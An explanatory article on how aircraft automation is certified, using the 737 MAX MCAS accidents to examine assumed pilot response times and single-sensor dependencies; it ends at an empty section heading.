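# Pilot response time and single-sensor dependencies in aircraft automation: how they are assumed, tested and disclosed

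## How airliner automation is approved, and what happened to the 737 MAX

Airliners carry automatic systems that move the flight controls without a command from the pilots. Before an airliner may carry passengers, its manufacturer must show a government regulator that these systems are safe when they fail as well as when they work. To show this for many failures, the manufacturer assumes that the pilots will notice the malfunction, understand it and correct it within a few seconds.

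The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case in which crews did not respond as the manufacturer had assumed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on the two aircraft died. On both flights, a sensor on the nose gave a false reading, and an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

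### Who approves an aircraft

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a report for the US Congress, distinguishes three approvals issued by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate allows the manufacturer to build aircraft to that design, and an airworthiness certificate covers each finished aircraft. The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service is mainly responsible for this work. A separate branch, the Flight Standards Service, inspects airlines and helps set the training pilots need for a new or modified design.

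A manufacturer that modifies an existing model can ask for an amended type certificate instead of a new one. The FAA agrees if it considers the changes too limited to require a substantially complete new investigation, and the manufacturer may then reuse some of its earlier tests and analyses. The FAA certified the first 737 in December 1967. Boeing applied in 2012 to amend the 737's certificate to include the MAX, and the FAA approved the MAX on 8 March 2017, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee on the Lion Air crash.

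US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work, and in 2009 the agency authorized Boeing to appoint employees who act as the FAA's representatives. These employees can decide, among other things, that a new design complies with the safety rules. A dedicated FAA office oversees them. According to a 2011 government audit cited by KNKT, such representatives at one aircraft manufacturer made about 90 percent of the compliance decisions for a new design. The FAA's instructions reserve some matters for its own staff, including special conditions for novel features and decisions critical to safety. In the same instructions, the FAA concedes that its staff have time for only a small fraction of the certification work.

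Regulators in other countries then review the American approval before their own airlines can fly the type. Indonesia's aviation authority sent a team to Boeing's plant near Seattle for ten days in April 2017, and MCAS came up during the briefings on the aircraft's systems. Indonesia completed its validation in May.

Once an aircraft is in service, the airline is responsible for maintaining it and training its crews. Captains must enter every mechanical irregularity in the aircraft's log. Airlines and repair stations report serious faults to the FAA, which can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or change something. Pilots use checklists to handle malfunctions, and they memorize the first steps of the most urgent ones.

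### Severity classes

The safety analysis of a new system starts with a functional hazard assessment. For each function of the aircraft, engineers work out what would happen if the function stopped or went wrong, and assign each failure a severity class. The class determines how rare the failure must be, and therefore how much redundancy the design needs. A system safety assessment must later show that the finished system meets the requirement.

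Industry practice sorts failures into four classes. The descriptions below follow the engineering standard that KNKT quotes, and the last column gives the customary upper limit on a failure's average probability per flight hour.

| Severity class | Effect of the failure | Customary limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
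| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, significantly more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or so much workload or physical distress that the crew may not perform its tasks accurately or completely | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Catastrophic | No continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) |

The probability limits differ between documents. The FAA circular that Boeing followed for the MAX dates from 1988 and has only three classes: minor, major and catastrophic. KNKT lists their limits as 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, which makes "major" a hundred times stricter than in the table. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency, instead equates Boeing's "major" with a "remote" probability, which usually means 10⁻⁵.

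A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, logs three million hours a year. At a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the fleet can expect about 30 major failures a year. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, it can expect one failure about every 330 years. Crews will therefore encounter major failures in ordinary service, and the "major" rating is sound only if crews can cope with those failures. Boeing gave this rating to unintended operation of MCAS.

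### How the original MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, in redesigned housings. Early in the design, Boeing found that these tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Too high an angle stalls the wing. Boeing responded with aerodynamic changes and with MCAS, which it added to the existing speed trim system. MCAS was meant to make the control column progressively harder to pull as the angle rose and to reduce the tendency to pitch up. Boeing first intended it for medium Mach numbers (speed relative to the speed of sound) and later extended it to low ones.

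MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pulling or pushing the control column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the stabilizer. The whole stabilizer can also pivot, and this movement, called stabilizer trim, changes the force the pilot must hold on the column. A cockpit indicator shows the stabilizer's position from 0 to about 17 units of one degree each, with lower numbers meaning more nose-down. An electric motor moves the stabilizer in response to switches on the pilots' control wheels or commands from the automatic systems. The pilots can also move the stabilizer by hand, using large wheels on the center console.

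If the stabilizer moves when it should not, pilots follow the runaway stabilizer procedure. They hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, use the cut-out switches to disconnect the electric motor, and trim by hand.

The original MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on Mach number. Boeing at first limited this movement to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers, falling to 0.65 degrees at high ones. Once the measured angle dropped far enough, MCAS returned the stabilizer to where it had been.

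The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with their trim switches, which also reset MCAS. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot's input ended, MCAS gave a new nose-down command. KNKT traces this behavior to an assumption that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft fully to neutral trim. If a sensor was stuck at a high reading, MCAS could activate again after every pilot input. If the pilot reversed only part of the movement each time, the trim ended each cycle further nose-down than the one before.

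Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS either. On all 737s, pulling back normally interrupts nose-down trim, but Boeing suppressed that interruption while MCAS was active because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling.

The MAX has an AOA vane on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. Two flight control computers alternated between flights, starting with the left one after power-up, and each read the vane on its own side. Another computer used the vanes to trigger the stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. A different one used the vane on each pilot's side to correct the airspeed and altitude shown to that pilot. One faulty vane could therefore cause a false stall warning and conflicting airspeeds and altitudes before MCAS had moved anything.

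### Lion Air, 28 and 29 October 2018

The Lion Air aircraft had flown fewer than 900 hours. From 26 October the captain's display repeatedly lost its airspeed and altitude readings, and on 28 October engineers at Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left AOA sensor. The old sensor had an intermittent electrical fault, and the computers detected it and discarded the sensor's data. The replacement read about 21 degrees higher than the sensor on the right (the NTSB gives about 20). The computers accepted this wrong reading as valid, and the flight recorder registered no AOA failure on either of the next two flights.

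That evening the aircraft left for Jakarta with 182 passengers. A third, off-duty pilot sat in the cockpit's spare seat. The captain's stick shaker started just after takeoff and continued until landing, about 96 minutes later. At about 400 feet the captain saw an IAS DISAGREE alert, which means the two pilots' airspeed readings differ. He compared both displays with the standby instrument, concluded that his own was wrong and gave the controls to the first officer.

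After the crew retracted the flaps, the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds. The third pilot warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain told the first officer to pitch up, and the first officer replied that the column was heavy. He trimmed nose-up, but a few seconds after he stopped, the stabilizer moved nose-down again. After this had happened three times, he found the column too heavy to hold.

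The captain then treated the problem as a runaway stabilizer and cut off electric trim, 2 minutes and 22 seconds after his radio call reporting an instrument failure. When he switched electric trim back on a few minutes later, the nose-down movement resumed almost at once, and he cut off the trim again for the rest of the flight. The crew trimmed by hand and continued to Jakarta. The captain told investigators that none of the three checklists he had used called for a landing at the nearest suitable airport.

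The captain reported the disagreement in speed and altitude in the aircraft's log, along with a warning light for the pressure in the control-feel system. He did not report the stick shaker or his use of the cut-out switches. Engineers flushed part of the left air data system, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft at 02:30. The captain also filed an electronic safety report, in which he wrote that the speed trim system had been "running to the wrong direction". The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 08:30, roughly two hours after the next flight crashed.

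That flight was Lion Air 610, with a new crew and 189 people on board. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway. Within 40 seconds the first officer called out airspeed and altitude disagreements, and he soon asked the air traffic controller what altitude the radar showed. The captain called for the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond.

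About two minutes after takeoff the flaps finished retracting, and the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed nose-up for five seconds. MCAS could not operate with the flaps extended, and they stayed out for about two and a half minutes. The crew then retracted them a second time, and the voice recorder captured no discussion of it.

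KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up trim inputs by the pilots from that moment until the end of the flight. Most of the MCAS commands ran for two to seven seconds before the captain interrupted them, usually with three to nine seconds of nose-up trim. Electric trim stayed on throughout, and his inputs generally brought the stabilizer back to about 5 units or more. Meanwhile, the first officer had trouble finding the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, then read it while also answering the radio.

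Ten minutes after takeoff the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer's trim inputs were shorter than the captain's. In the last 54 seconds of the recording, the automatic trim ran nose-down for about 24 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed nose-up for ten. The stabilizer went from 5.4 units to nearly zero, and the force he applied to the column rose to 93 pounds. He told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was arranging an altitude with the controller, answered that it was okay. Seconds later the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

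### Ethiopian Airlines, 10 March 2019

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the MAX flight manual because a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim. Ethiopian Airlines recorded that it had made the change. Four months later, its flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board and the captain flying.

The most detailed account is the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The NTSB (2023) published concerns about several of the bureau's findings, but both agencies describe the same sequence of trim inputs from the flight data.

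Shortly after liftoff the left AOA reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one never went above 15.3. The captain's stick shaker started and continued almost to the end. His airspeed and altitude readings dropped below the first officer's, and a master caution light and an anti-ice light came on. According to the NTSB, this crew also received the airspeed and altitude disagreement alerts, as both Lion Air crews had. The captain engaged the autopilot on his third attempt. It stayed on for about half a minute, while the crew began to retract the flaps, and then disconnected by itself.

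Four seconds later, with the flaps up, MCAS ran for nine seconds. It moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units, the full 2.5 degrees available to it. A ground proximity alert sounded, and the captain was pulling with a force of about 90 pounds. He trimmed nose-up for two seconds, which recovered only 0.2 units. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS started again. This time he trimmed nose-up for nine seconds, which cut the MCAS command short and brought the stabilizer back to 2.3 units. The first officer twice suggested the cut-out switches, and the captain agreed. The crew most likely used them 38 seconds after MCAS first activated. Another MCAS command five seconds later did not move the stabilizer.

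The crew had stopped MCAS, but the aircraft was still far out of trim. For the next two and a half minutes they held the nose up with an average pull of 94 pounds. The certification rules for normal maneuvers allow 75 pounds for a short time with both hands on the wheel, and 10 pounds for a long time. The engines remained close to takeoff power, and 43 seconds after the cut-out the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The overspeed warning sounded while the stick shaker was still active. The first officer offered to trim by hand, as the earlier Lion Air crew had done, but within seconds he reported that it was not working.

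The captain then said "put them up", and the voice recorder picked up a click like the sound of the cut-out switches. Two brief nose-up trim inputs show that electric trim was on again. About five seconds after the second input, MCAS ran for five seconds and moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1. The nose dropped, and the pilots could not raise it. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau gives their greatest pull in these last seconds as 110 pounds in one passage and 180 in another. The recorders stopped 23 seconds after this last activation, with the aircraft at about 500 knots and its nose more than 40 degrees below the horizon.

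Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide. The grounding lasted 20 months, until the FAA approved a modified design and new pilot training in November 2020.

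## Setting a pilot response time

A pilot who corrects a malfunction notices that something is wrong, diagnoses it, chooses what to do and starts doing it. Certification documents group these four stages into two periods. Recognition time runs from the first effect of the failure until the pilot realizes that something needs correcting. Reaction time runs from then until the pilot begins to correct it. Response time is the sum of the two.

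A pilot can realize that something needs correcting without knowing what is wrong. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), its current advisory circular on autopilots and related systems, defines the recognition point for an abrupt failure as the moment when a pilot with no outside view can be expected to recognize "the need to take action". The pilot may still have to diagnose the failure and choose a response after that point, and the reaction time must then cover both. On the Lion Air flight of 28 October, the first officer felt that the control column was heavy before the captain recognized a runaway stabilizer.

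*Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a literature review for the FAA, summarizes a series of simulator studies from the early 1980s that timed each stage of pilots' responses to alerts requiring immediate action. The studies covered one aircraft type. Pilots needed two to three seconds to detect the message, five to six seconds to decide what to do, and one or two seconds to begin. The researchers who ran the studies concluded that designers should allow eight to eleven seconds in all, whereas the usual figure in certification is four seconds.

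### The delays in flight-test guidance

Under the FAA's autopilot regulation, *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329*, a malfunction may not produce hazardous loads or hazardous deviations from the flight path, assuming the pilot begins to correct it "within a reasonable period of time". Specific response times appear in advisory circulars, which describe an acceptable way to comply with a regulation, and not in the regulation itself.

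In a typical test, engineers simulate a failure at the most critical combination of weight, speed, altitude and flap setting. The test pilot lets the failure act until the recognition point, waits a further fixed delay, and then recovers. The recovery must not require dangerous maneuvers or excessive force on the controls. A longer delay makes the test harder to pass because the aircraft has more time to leave its flight path.

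The table gives delays from the autopilot circular and from the FAA's *AC 25-7D* (2018), its general flight-test guide for airliners.

| Failure or test | Delay before corrective action | Circular |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot failure in climb, cruise, descent or holding | 3 seconds after recognition | AC 25.1329-1C |
| Autopilot failure in maneuvering flight or on approach | 1 second after recognition | AC 25.1329-1C |
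| Autopilot failure just before landing, for example below 80 feet | None after recognition | AC 25.1329-1C |
| Several tests of unintended speed increases | 3 seconds after passing the maximum operating speed | AC 25-7D |
| Failure of a system that controls the speed of all propellers together | 5 seconds from the failure to the first movement of the cockpit control | AC 25-7D |

The time assumed for a pilot to recognize an abrupt autopilot failure should normally be at least one second. A manufacturer that wants to assume less must justify it, for example with additional tests. The circular sets no standard time for a failure that develops slowly. Instead, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on a sign that the pilot would notice, such as an altitude alert or a certain deviation on the approach display. The FAA acknowledges that a slow sideways drift in cruise may go unrecognized "for a significant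 period of time".

The three-second delay is at least as old as the FAA's *Automatic Pilot System Approval* (1968). There the FAA explained that earlier certification programs had accepted three seconds between the aircraft's response to an autopilot malfunction and the pilot's corrective action. Test crews had detected this response with an accelerometer or similar instruments. Pilots in ordinary service had no such instruments, so the FAA moved the start of the three seconds to when the pilot became aware of the malfunction. This made the test stricter, because the time taken to recognize the malfunction no longer counted toward the three seconds.

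The FAA said it kept the number because past programs had accepted it and operating procedures at the time required at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times. It cited no measurements of pilots. It also called one second "reasonable" for turning flight without citing data. The 1968 circular set no minimum for recognition, so the one-second minimum in the current version came later. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) replaced the 1968 circular.

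Another three-second figure comes from the rule on out-of-trim flight, section 25.255 of the Federal Aviation Regulations. The flight-test guide traces this rule to accidental high-speed dives in early jets with movable stabilizers. When the stabilizer was set too far nose-down and the aircraft accelerated, the elevators were too weak to raise the nose. The pilots could not trim nose-up either, because the air loads on the stabilizer stalled its motor. The FAA responded with a special condition for most airliners of this design and later made it a general rule.

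To comply, a manufacturer trims the aircraft for cruise and then mistrims it, in both the nose-up and nose-down directions. The aircraft starts the test out of trim by either three seconds of movement at the trim system's normal rate or the largest mistrim the autopilot can hold in level flight, whichever is greater. Test pilots then check that the aircraft remains controllable and that they can pull out of a dive with acceptable forces. The three-second figure was still in the rule in mid-2026, according to *Out-of-trim characteristics* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations.

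### How a test delay became a design assumption

After the MAX accidents, an international panel of specialists, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reviewed how the FAA had certified the aircraft's flight controls. According to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), manufacturers seemed to add the flight-test delays of one second for recognition and three seconds for reaction, and to assume that an airline pilot would respond correctly within those four seconds. Boeing made this assumption for runaway stabilizer failures. On the MAX, it implied that an erroneous MCAS command would move the stabilizer only a little over one degree before the pilot responded, a movement that should not be hard to overcome.

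In a flight test, four seconds is the earliest the pilot may begin to recover the aircraft, but as a design assumption it is the latest the pilot is assumed to begin. A successful test shows that the aircraft can be recovered after a four-second delay. It cannot show that airline pilots will respond that quickly, because the test pilot had been told to wait.

The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's recognition and reaction times and could not tell what those times were based on. It also questioned whether the 1968 reasoning still applied. Autopilots have become more reliable, and cockpits now have better alerts and displays, so the pilot flying may no longer watch the automation as closely. Some modern failures are subtle, and automation can hide a failure until it is serious.

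The panel's main objection was that a test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and what to do about it, while a line pilot on a scheduled flight expects no malfunction. The FAA had tried to limit this problem in 1968 by allowing pilots in approach tests to know the purpose of the flight but not when the failure would occur. Even so, a pilot waiting for an autopilot failure has much less to diagnose than one who could be facing any kind of fault.

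The guidance also required manufacturers to justify a recognition time below one second, but let them assume exactly one second without justification, even for a failure that might take far longer to recognize. The panel doubted that manufacturers were following the spirit of the guidance, which states that recognition depends on the failure.

The argument for assuming a short response time to MCAS mostly concerns how quickly pilots would notice a problem. MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off, so one of the pilots was already holding the column and could feel the force change. The autopilot circular allows a similar assumption, that pilots who steer by hand through the autopilot begin recovery at the recognition point with no further delay. Pilots may still need time to work out why the column is heavy, since there are several possible causes and pulling harder is a natural first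 response to all of them.

The panel recommended that the FAA base recognition and reaction times on scientific studies that account for surprise and operating conditions. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA Boeing Max Certification Report* (2019), FAA Administrator Steve Dickson promised to review every recommendation.

### Stabilizer travel in four and ten seconds

The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports that MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. The longer the pilot took to respond, the farther the stabilizer moved, up to a limit of 2.5 degrees for one activation at low Mach numbers. With the flaps up, the pilots' electric trim moved the stabilizer at only 0.2 degrees per second, so undoing an MCAS command took about a third longer than the command itself.

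| Pilot's delay | Nose-down travel | Nose-up trim needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.81 degrees | 4.1 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 1.08 degrees | 5.4 seconds |
| 8 seconds | 2.16 degrees | 10.8 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 2.5 degrees (2.7 without the limit) | 12.5 seconds |

MCAS took just over nine seconds to reach its limit, which matches the first activation on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. If pilots respond in four seconds, they stop the stabilizer movement before it is half complete. If they take the eight to eleven seconds that Cardosi and colleagues report for urgent alerts, MCAS completes most or all of the movement. According to the House Transportation Committee, a Boeing test pilot's ten-second response proved catastrophic in a simulator scenario.

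A single full MCAS activation moved the stabilizer about four times as far as the mistrim in Boeing's out-of-trim test. Boeing showed compliance with section 25.255 at a mistrim of 0.6 degrees nose-down, which is three seconds of movement at the pilots' trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second. Three seconds at the MCAS rate would have given 0.81 degrees. The review panel pointed out that a failure could move the stabilizer at this higher rate, and it asked the FAA to reconsider the three seconds for automatic trim systems.

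Delay also makes it harder to trim by hand if the pilots then cut off electric trim. The force needed to turn the manual trim wheel rises with airspeed and with the distance from the trimmed position. The panel warned that this force could become significant when pilots reasonably take longer to respond than Boeing assumed. The Ethiopian crew tried to trim by hand in these conditions and failed.

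The figures in the table also apply to only one activation. If a pilot stops every MCAS command after exactly four seconds and then trims nose-up for three, each cycle moves the stabilizer 1.08 degrees nose-down and 0.6 degrees back, a net change of 0.48 degrees nose-down. After five cycles the stabilizer is 2.4 degrees further nose-down, nearly as far as one uninterrupted activation would have moved it, although the pilot met the four-second assumption every time. Boeing's analysis therefore also depended on pilots trimming away the force completely. Its hazard assessment assumed, based on the FAA's flight-test guide, that a pilot would immediately reduce or eliminate high control forces by retrimming or by changing the configuration or flight conditions. The panel found that the accident crews did not do this.

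### How long pilots take to respond

Pilots can respond within four seconds when an alert is clear and the correct action is always the same. In data reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, pilots most often took two seconds to respond to warnings that the aircraft was about to fly into the ground, regardless of the type of alert.

Research on collision warnings shows that pilots respond faster when they are prepared. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System warns pilots of nearby traffic and then, if necessary, instructs them to climb or descend. In an early simulator study described by Cardosi and colleagues, pilots took between one and seven seconds to move the controls after such an instruction. In a later study of another prototype, the traffic warning came 40 seconds before the instruction, and pilots received several instructions during the session. Their response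 time was under two seconds, but they took longer when the system reversed an instruction, for example by ordering a climb after a descent. The FAA's manual for the system allows five seconds for a response.

Pilots respond more slowly when they have to work out what is happening. The most relevant evidence cited by the Joint Authorities Technical Review is *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013), a study of qualified airline pilots who were actively flying. Their recognition and reaction times were substantially longer than those in the FAA circulars, even for events they expected, so surprise cannot account for the whole difference.

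The panel also cited three FAA reports, from 1997, 2002 and 2005, on general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines and the military. These pilots took many seconds, and in some cases many minutes, to recognize and respond to malfunctions. The reports are weaker evidence about airliners, which have two pilots with more training and different equipment, but they show that a malfunction can go unrecognized for far longer than a few seconds.

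A 2015 experiment by Dehais and colleagues, also reviewed by Cardosi and colleagues, tested pilots' understanding of an autopilot. Sixteen pilots from a French aerospace engineering school flew a simulator. An air traffic controller told them to speed up and to descend 5,000 feet at no less than 1,000 feet per minute. The automation instead leveled the aircraft off to keep the speed within limits. Only seven pilots assessed the situation correctly and reduced speed, taking 18 seconds on average. When the researchers added cues that showed the conflict between the pilot's settings and the automation, all the pilots responded appropriately, and faster.

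The 18-second average covers only the pilots who responded correctly. The other nine had no correct response to time, so the average overstates how well the group did. The participants' experience with automated functions also ranged from 15 to 700 hours, and the researchers did not examine how it affected the results. The experiment is more useful as evidence that cues can prevent confusion than as a source for a pilot response time.

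Clewley and Nixon (2023) found that pilots in a simulator made more errors and responded more slowly in atypical events than in a random selection of safety events. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) combined simulator tests with a computer model of attention to compare different forms of warning in *Cognitive response efficiency under varying audiovisual display modalities of flight deck warnings*. They concluded that warnings that use additional senses can direct a pilot's attention in time, but may also increase mental workload. On both MAX accident flights, crews faced several warnings at once.

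Accident investigators have allowed much longer times than certification engineers. After an Airbus A320 struck a flock of birds and ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, the NTSB used simulations to find out whether the aircraft could have reached an airport. It allowed 35 seconds for the crew to recognize the bird strike, understand how much thrust they had lost and choose a course of action. Cardosi and colleagues note that this figure was not based on referenced data either.

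The MAX flights show that a pilot's response time depends on which action counts as the response. The captain of Lion Air 610 usually trimmed against MCAS about as quickly as Boeing had assumed, but he never cut off electric trim, which, unlike trimming, would have stopped MCAS from activating again. The Ethiopian crew did both, about half a minute apart, so a designer would get very different response times from that flight depending on whether they counted the first trim input or the cut-out.

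### Fixed times and measured distributions

A fixed delay has practical advantages. Every test pilot can wait the same three seconds, so a second team can repeat the test and the FAA can compare one aircraft with another. The manufacturer does not need to recruit airline crews or deceive them about what will happen. It can also use the delay early in a design, before a realistic simulator of the new cockpit exists.

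Its weakness is that response times vary between pilots, and their distribution shifts with the failure, the workload, the available cues and the pilots' training. A designer needs to know how many pilots would miss a given time limit, which an average does not show. The distribution also has to include pilots who never find the right response.

A test needs many crews to measure how often pilots respond too late. If a proportion p of crews would respond too late, the probability that n randomly chosen crews all respond in time is (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n crews do respond in time, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5 percent. For three crews, that limit is 63 percent. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 crews would be late, a manufacturer would need to test 299 crews, and all of them would have to respond in time.

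Actual tests are far smaller. According to Cardosi and colleagues, the tests that help the FAA decide how much training pilots need for a new or modified aircraft usually involve two or three crews in addition to FAA pilots, so experts have to interpret the results. Choosing pilots from several airlines or with different levels of experience makes the sample more realistic but increases the variation, so more pilots are needed. In one study they cite, pilots whose first language was not English took longer to respond to malfunctions because they had trouble with the technical words.

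Even a large simulator experiment measures what the paper calls a "best case", because many things can make performance worse on a real flight. Times measured for one task and one group of pilots may not apply to others. Test pilots are a poor substitute for line pilots because experts diagnose and solve problems differently. Manufacturers sometimes collect response times when they develop new systems, but they treat the data as proprietary and rarely publish them. The paper suggests searching the FAA's collection of airline safety data instead, although the cost and existing agreements with data suppliers could be obstacles.

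In *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), human factors specialists from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association propose a compromise. Companies could keep using standard recognition and reaction times, but they should validate the time they assume for a particular failure with representative pilots in realistic conditions, including surprise. If the pilots are slower than assumed, the company should revise the design and the safety assessment as appropriate. The specialists note that no guidance yet explains how to validate assumptions about crews in a functional hazard assessment, and they want industry to develop a method.

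The Joint Authorities Technical Review had proposed a similar division of work, with a stricter test at the end. Manufacturers would supply validated recognition and reaction times for each failure, taking into account everything else the failure causes in the cockpit. Test pilots would then wait that full time before starting to recover. This would keep the repeatable flight test but replace its universal delay with one measured for each failure. The expensive measurements could be reserved for failures where a few seconds make a large difference to the outcome, as they did with MCAS.

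### The response-time requirement in US law

Section 119 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, prohibits the FAA from issuing a new or amended type certificate unless the manufacturer has shown that its design accounts for "realistic assumptions" about the time pilots need to respond to non-normal conditions. The rule covers airliners with 30 or more passenger seats and cargo versions of them. It is now section 44743(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, under *Pilot training requirements*.

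To count as realistic, the assumptions must be based on test data, analysis or another technical method of validation, and must take account of the generally accepted consensus among human factors experts. The four-second assumption for MCAS would have been hard to justify on either condition, because the review panel found no studies that supported it and several that contradicted it.

The prohibition starts the day after the FAA issues regulations under section 119(c)(6), a condition that was still in the code as printed in April 2026. GAMA reproduces the steps that lead to those regulations, which include an expert review of the assumptions that the FAA and manufacturers make about pilots. The FAA had 30 days from the passage of the Act to begin the review. It had to examine pilot response times in particular, including for failures that set off several conflicting alerts, and consider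 differences in pilot competence and training around the world.

The FAA had to report the results to Congress within 30 days of the review's end. It then had to issue the regulations needed to carry out those recommendations that the FAA administrator considered necessary for safety. Section 119(c) sets no deadline for finishing the review or issuing the regulations. If the administrator decides that no regulation is needed, the prohibition does not take effect. Congress thus made realistic response times a condition of certification, but let the FAA decide when, and in effect whether, the condition would apply.

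In the meantime, the FAA had started a literature review on how quickly pilots respond to alerts. It was the only activity listed under the response-time provision in *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities*, a presentation by Abbott (2021), the agency's chief scientific and technical advisor on flight deck human factors. Three years later, Cardosi and colleagues wrote that the FAA was still compiling data on pilot performance and that more research was needed on assessing manufacturers' response-time assumptions.

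Their findings also make the reference to scientific consensus harder to apply. They concluded that the more specific a finding is, such as a response time in seconds for a given situation, the less it applies to other situations. Experts may therefore agree that four seconds is too short for many failures but not on a replacement. A manufacturer would then have to produce its own evidence for each important failure.

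Section 115 of the same Act directs the FAA to write regulations for amended type certificates, the kind of approval the MAX received. The regulations would require manufacturers to assess how every significant design change affects the safety of the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times, and to update the assessment after each further significant change. Manufacturers would also have to give FAA staff the data and assumptions behind the assessment.

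## Classifying a failure when the pilot is the safeguard

The severity of a malfunction often depends on how the pilots respond. If the stabilizer starts moving nose-down and a pilot stops it within a few seconds, the passengers may notice nothing, but if nobody stops it, the aircraft may crash. Engineers usually assume that the pilots will respond correctly when they rate the malfunction, so the rating reflects both the failure and the assumed response.

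### The steps of a functional hazard assessment

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers begin with the aircraft as a whole and work down to individual systems. For a function such as MCAS, they:

1. Name the function.
2. List the ways it can go wrong. MCAS can fail to operate when the aircraft needs it, or operate when the aircraft does not. Boeing called the second case "uncommanded MCAS".
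3. Choose the flight conditions, such as speed, altitude and flap setting.
4. Work out the effects on the aircraft, the crew and the other people on board.
5. Assign a severity class. According to KNKT, engineers draw on accident data, regulatory guidance, earlier designs and, where useful, the opinions of flight crews.
6. Derive the design's safety requirements from the class.

Engineers use the assumed pilot response to work out the effects of a failure. How far the stabilizer moves depends on when the pilot stops it, and the force on the column depends on how much of the movement the pilot then reverses. The crew's workload depends on whether the problem recurs. However, colleagues who later use the assigned class may see only the word "major" and a probability limit, without the pilot response the engineers assumed.

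The system safety assessment then checks the finished design in two ways. A failure modes and effects analysis starts from each component and traces what happens if it fails. A fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted outcome, works back to the failures that could cause it, and calculates how likely they are.

### Boeing's four assumptions

Boeing told the NTSB that it had used these assumptions, among others, when it assessed MCAS failures in an engineering simulator:

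- Pilots readily recognize an uncommanded input and can override it by moving the flight controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
- Countering the failure does not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot immediately reduces or eliminates increased control forces by retrimming or by changing the configuration or flight conditions.
- The crew follows memorized procedures to eliminate the failure or limit its effects.

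Boeing used the same assumptions for the flight controls of all its models. In a 2019 presentation, it explained why these assumptions had led to a "major" rating for MCAS in normal flight. Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the column becoming heavier, and that they could return to level flight with the column alone or with trim. If the nose-down movement was continuous, it assumed they would recognize a runaway stabilizer and follow that procedure.

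The crews' first reactions were close to what Boeing expected. On Lion Air flight 610 the captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, and the crew of the previous flight did so within two or three seconds. But the captain of flight 610 did not trim until MCAS had finished its ten-second movement, and when it activated a second time he trimmed after eight seconds. KNKT considers this delay understandable, because the pilots were reacting to the force on the column and had already countered it by pulling.

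Recognizing a runaway stabilizer took much longer. The crew of the previous flight used the cut-out switches only after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations. A typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped by itself, was overridden by the pilots' trim switches and then paused for five seconds. The stick shaker may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel.

Boeing expected crews to follow the runaway procedure but regarded the cut-out switches as "available but not required", because the column or the trim switches would be enough. KNKT rejects the view that the cut-out switches were not required. On 28 October the crew kept control for a while by trimming, but MCAS activated repeatedly until they used the cut-out switches.

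### From the rating to the number of sensors

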